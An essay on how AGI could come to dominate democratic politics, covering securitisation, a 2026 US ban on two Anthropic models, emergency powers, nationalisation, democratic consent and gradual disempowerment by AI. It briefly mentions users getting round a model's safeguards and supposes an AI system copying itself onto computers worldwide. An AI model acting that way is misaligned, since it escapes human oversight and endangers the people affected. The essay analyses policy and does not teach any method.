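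A 2019 report by a US national security commission mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied to it concerned militarisation and 3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2% concerned militarisation and 20% regulation. The gap shows that two parts of one government can describe the same technology in ways that lead to very different policies. It doesn't show that American policy became calmer over those years, because the documents came from different kinds of bodies.

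Scientists' statements more often describe a danger to all humanity. A government can sometimes protect its own country and everyone else with the same measure. For example, if the United States made companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that mainly feared a rival's AGI might speed up its own project and take less care. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that, at the extreme, a country might bomb another's data centres to stop it from developing AGI first.

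### Ninety minutes in June

The American government came close to securitising AI in June 2026. *License to Model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes an executive order of 2 June that invited developers to let officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was voluntary and created no licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

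Officials had found that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and they feared cyberattacks. Anthropic called the response "disproportionate". The company warned that the same approach could stop every leading developer from releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

This is only a partial example of securitisation. The government used an existing export law, and it feared cyberattacks, not a threat to the country's survival. It also acted without first persuading Congress or the public. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies securitisation theory to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing on AGI, stresses that a securitising claim succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. In June the audience that mattered most was one company, which chose to negotiate instead of going to court.

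HSF Kramer thinks other companies might also do better by cooperating. That is sensible advice for a company, but private negotiations leave voters knowing little about what the government demanded or whether the danger justified it. A court case would produce public arguments and a ruling that binds the government next time.

### Secrecy, emergency powers and state control

Secrecy would be the most serious problem for consent, because people can't vote on a project they don't know about. Some secrecy would have good reasons behind it, since criminals could use a published safety test that explained how to make a model design a virus. But secrecy could also hide a failed test, or an instruction that the model should obey the president personally. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first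 atomic bombs. Most members of Congress who voted money for the original project didn't know what it was for.

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 2001, and presidents of both parties renewed it for more than two decades. An emergency over AGI would be even harder to end, because nobody could say when the danger had passed.

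Governments may also stretch old powers to fit AI. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, against Anthropic (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Lawfare points out that the act's powers of compulsion were meant for steel mills and tank factories, and argues that Congress should make the rules for military AI. Congress would be slower, but legislators would have to defend their votes in public.

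Some people want the state to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. That is a fair warning, but governments have sometimes heeded such calls. In 1946 Congress gave the American government ownership of the country's nuclear material, and few people now wish it had left plutonium to private companies.

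State ownership would let voters dismiss the people in charge, which they can't do to a company's directors. But if the project were secret, voters wouldn't know whether it had gone well. State ownership would also give the technology to the organisation that already controls the police and the army, which would make it easier for a leader to use AI to seize power.

### When the threat is real

Calling something securitisation doesn't show that the claim of danger is false. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say the term means only that the claim has persuaded people. Some critics of Buzan and his colleagues argue that governments should treat climate change as an emergency, so that they commit enough money and effort to it.

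Delay can be deadly too. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. If an AI system were copying itself on to computers around the world, spending a month on committee hearings could be disastrous. But acting on a false alarm also does harm. The June ban cut off businesses and researchers in many countries, and one legal technology company sued because its Canadian staff had lost access.

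Legislatures can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance who may act in an emergency, on what evidence and for how long. An official could then shut down a dangerous system within an hour, but would have to explain the decision to a court within days. The power would expire unless legislators renewed it. This would work better for a sudden accident than for an alleged emergency over a rival's progress, because that could go on for decades.

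Much of AI policy doesn't need emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that governments already make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers report test results, and could ask the same of AI developers. They think governments could probably register, monitor and control every powerful AI system only if people saw AI as a security threat. A worldwide ban on AGI would need at least that much monitoring, so its supporters would find it hard to avoid describing AI as a threat to survival.

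### Whether a democracy should permit AGI at all

Some democratic theorists think the problem began before any government declared an emergency, when companies decided to build AGI without asking anyone. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They argue that the people are sovereign and should govern together as equals. AGI would transform everyone's life, yet a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it. Lazar and Pascal conclude that this is plainly undemocratic, and that a debate about safety rules is incomplete unless it also covers whether to build AGI.

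One objection is that free societies generally let people invent things without asking permission, and that nobody voted on the internet, for example. Lazar and Pascal could answer that AGI would change far more, and that its makers say so. In their view, a choice that people make passively, by default, isn't good enough, so a legislature wouldn't give adequate consent to AGI just by not banning it.

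They use human cloning to show that societies can stop a technology. The comparison is weak because countries lost almost nothing to their rivals by giving up cloning, but might lose a great deal by giving up AGI. The argument also raises the problem of which people should decide. Americans could vote to build something that would transform life in Kenya, and Kenyans would have no vote on it.

Lazar and Pascal also doubt that companies can make the process democratic by consulting the public, because a company that invites opinions still decides which questions to ask and can ignore the answers. For instance, it might let people comment on how a chatbot should discuss religion but not on whether to train a larger model. Lazar and Pascal propose close democratic oversight and a well-funded public developer of AI alongside private ones.

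Some people would still worry about AGI even if the public chose it and engineers made it safe. Schools, companies and agencies would have good reason to let AGI write and enforce rules if it did so better than most people. People might later let it decide which problems to tackle, and finally what society should value. Nobody would need to seize power, because people would give it up for better results. Keeping a person in charge of the off switch might not help much, since people who supervise an automated system that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.

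### Who gains from talking about AGI

If Lazar and Pascal are right, a political singularity would be good for democracy in at least one way, because the public would confront the question that companies had answered for it. O'Sullivan expects the opposite, arguing that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose employers use software to time their movements, and people who look at violent images all day to train content filters. He thinks such talk also leaves decisions to a few companies, because public debate seems dispensable when extinction is at stake.

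The point about attention is plausible, but some evidence from 2026 counts against it. Fear of superintelligence was unusually widespread in September, and candidates campaigned that autumn on jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. At that level of attention, one worry about AI seems to have encouraged others. This might change if AGI took half of all political attention. In early 2020, concern about Covid-19 raised concern about the economy but reduced concern about the environment. Similarly, job losses might stay on the agenda because people could connect them with AGI, while biased software in welfare offices might drop off it.

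Warnings about dangerous models haven't always benefited the companies. They helped persuade the American government that it could switch a model off in 90 minutes. O'Sullivan's argument fits the voluntary agreements better, because the companies do most of the work in those and officials depend on them for information.

His proposals are close to those of Lazar and Pascal. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses of AI such as facial recognition, public or cooperative ownership of some computing power, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He also thinks the public should decide whether anyone pursues AGI, so he agrees that the question belongs in politics. He objects mainly to people discussing it as though AGI were inevitable and nothing else about AI mattered.

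### Too much state or too little

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) worry about two opposite dangers. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights.

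New technology has shifted the balance of power between state and society before. Factories brought workers together in large numbers, which made it easier for them to organise and harder for rulers to suppress them. Democratic governments adapted by creating social insurance and recognising collective bargaining. AGI could help a state watch everyone at once and predict what they would do. But if AGI were cheap and widely available, private groups might become so capable that the state could no longer make them obey the law, and people might stop seeing much point in having a government.

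This makes the political choice harder, because protecting against one danger can increase the other. To keep AGI away from criminals, a government would need to know who owned powerful computers and what they were running. Without that surveillance, it would have to trust thousands of strangers not to misuse AGI. If politics came to centre on AGI, one party might campaign against the despotic state and another against the absent one, both with some justification.

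Bullock and colleagues also think AGI could improve democracy. One member of parliament has to represent tens of thousands of people who disagree with one another. If an AI agent explained the choices, voters could give separate instructions on AGI, housing and tax, and the winner of a single-issue election would have weaker grounds for claiming a mandate on all three. But voters would have to trust whoever built the agent, and a company that opposed restrictions on AGI would be a poor choice to build it.

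### What Brexit and Covid-19 displaced

Even a government with a perfect mandate has limited time and staff, and Brexit used up a great deal of both. The British government cancelled the 2018 Queen's Speech, which would normally have announced new bills, so that Parliament could concentrate on Brexit. The session ran for more than two years and was the longest since the seventeenth century. According to the National Audit Office, about 22,000 civil servants were working on Brexit at the peak in October 2019, and departments spent at least £4.4 billion on preparations.

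Brexit delayed other policies. In 2017 British ministers promised a paper on how to pay for the care of elderly and disabled people, but they postponed it several times and never published it. Brexit wasn't the only reason. The government had lost its majority that year after a disastrous attempt to reform social care, and might have avoided the subject anyway.

Some large decisions still went through. In 2018 the government promised the health service in England an extra £20.5 billion a year by 2023, and Theresa May said that money saved by leaving the European Union would cover part of it. A year later the House of Commons approved a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 after about 90 minutes of debate and without a vote. A dominant issue can therefore help a policy that politicians connect with it, and let an expensive policy pass with very little scrutiny. Brexit also made new policies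 possible, such as replacing England's farm subsidies, which were based mainly on land area, with payments for looking after wildlife and soil.

Covid-19 displaced other medical care more than it displaced legislation. Hospitals postponed operations, and the waiting list for planned treatment in England grew from about 4.6 million cases in February 2020 to 7.7 million in September 2023, though the list was already growing before the pandemic and strikes later lengthened it. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 23 million children missed basic vaccinations against other diseases in 2020, 3.7 million more than the year before.

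Governments also did things that had seemed impossible. Companies and public laboratories produced effective vaccines in under a year. Within roughly two months, local councils in England offered emergency accommodation to about 15,000 people who were sleeping on the streets or at risk of it. In the United States, larger payments to families helped to cut child poverty to a record low of 5.2% in 2021, by a measure that counts government benefits. The rate rose to 12.4% when the payments ended. Governments found the money while public attention was on the emergency, but much of the help stopped once the emergency was over.

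### Which policies AGI would put at risk

AGI has not yet taken over any country's agenda, so what follows is inferred from Brexit and Covid-19. The policies most likely to be delayed would be those that need a new law and a determined minister, have no deadline, and help people who put little pressure on politicians. Social care, prison reform and local government finance all fit this description. Politicians could put them off for another year, and Fisher's proposed ceasefire on every other issue would give them a respectable excuse.

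Policies with distant benefits, such as building sea walls, would be even easier to postpone than they are now, because the prospect of AGI makes them look like a worse investment, although the country would still need the sea walls if AGI didn't arrive.

Pensions and other benefits that are paid automatically by law should be safer, at least at first, because officials can keep paying them without a new decision. Cities, states and provinces could also keep running schools and buses while the national government argued about AGI. Some policies would benefit, including those on power stations, cybersecurity, defences against engineered diseases and support for unemployed people. Their supporters would have an incentive to describe them as AGI policies, even if another description fit better.

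AGI could crowd out most other new legislation without taking up most of a legislature's time. Suppose a legislature sits for 1,000 hours a year and spends 600 of them on business it can't avoid, such as the budget. If it spends another 300 hours on AGI, or 30% of the total, the time left for other new laws falls by three-quarters, from 400 hours to 100.

A government could hire more staff and set up a separate committee for AGI, as many did for Brexit and Covid-19. This would help with drafting and research, but less with decisions that only a prime minister or president can make, since a country has only one such leader.

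### Elections that stop mattering

All of this assumes that elections still affect what governments do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could change that without a coup or a machine rebellion. They argue that governments serve people partly because people can vote, protest and sue, and partly because governments depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gets less notice because no state has ever been free of it. Like Carvalho and Davidson, they expect AI to weaken it.

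If AI did most of that work, elections could continue much as before, and politicians would still win or lose their seats. But they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. A legislature could set up a board to check the systems, but the board would need other AI systems to understand what it was checking. People could still protest, but a government that didn't need their labour would lose little by ignoring them, and it might be able to predict and prevent the protests.

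The obvious remedies could make things worse. A party might win an election by promising to tax AI companies and give every citizen an income. People would be better off, but they would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could weaken the pressure on governments to listen to their citizens. A later government could threaten to cut the payments, and people without jobs could not strike in response.

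*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because a financial crash, a war or a wave of strikes could interrupt that progress, and people usually have the most power to interrupt something before it is complete. In reply to part of this objection, Kulveit and colleagues think companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't, so each would be under pressure to carry on even if most people disliked the result.

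If they are right, AGI could dominate democratic politics only briefly, after the public became preoccupied with it and before governments stopped needing the public. Suppose AGI became the main issue in 2032 and elections had lost most of their effect by 2040. Americans would have two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, in which the argument could still change much. After that, polls might show overwhelming concern about AGI, but that concern would make little difference.

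It would be hard to know when votes had stopped mattering. One test is to compare places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. If both ended up with the same policies, votes might no longer matter, or the parties might have agreed on those policies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching how much governments rely on AI to make policy and interpret the law, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

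A gradual loss of power to AI might also never become the main political issue. Slavery, Brexit and Covid-19 forced governments into decisions they couldn't avoid. With AI, an agency would replace some of its staff one year and a court would adopt an AI adviser the next, and each change would probably save money. Voters would have to object while services were improving. They could demand laws that kept people in charge of important decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to make such laws mostly stopgaps.
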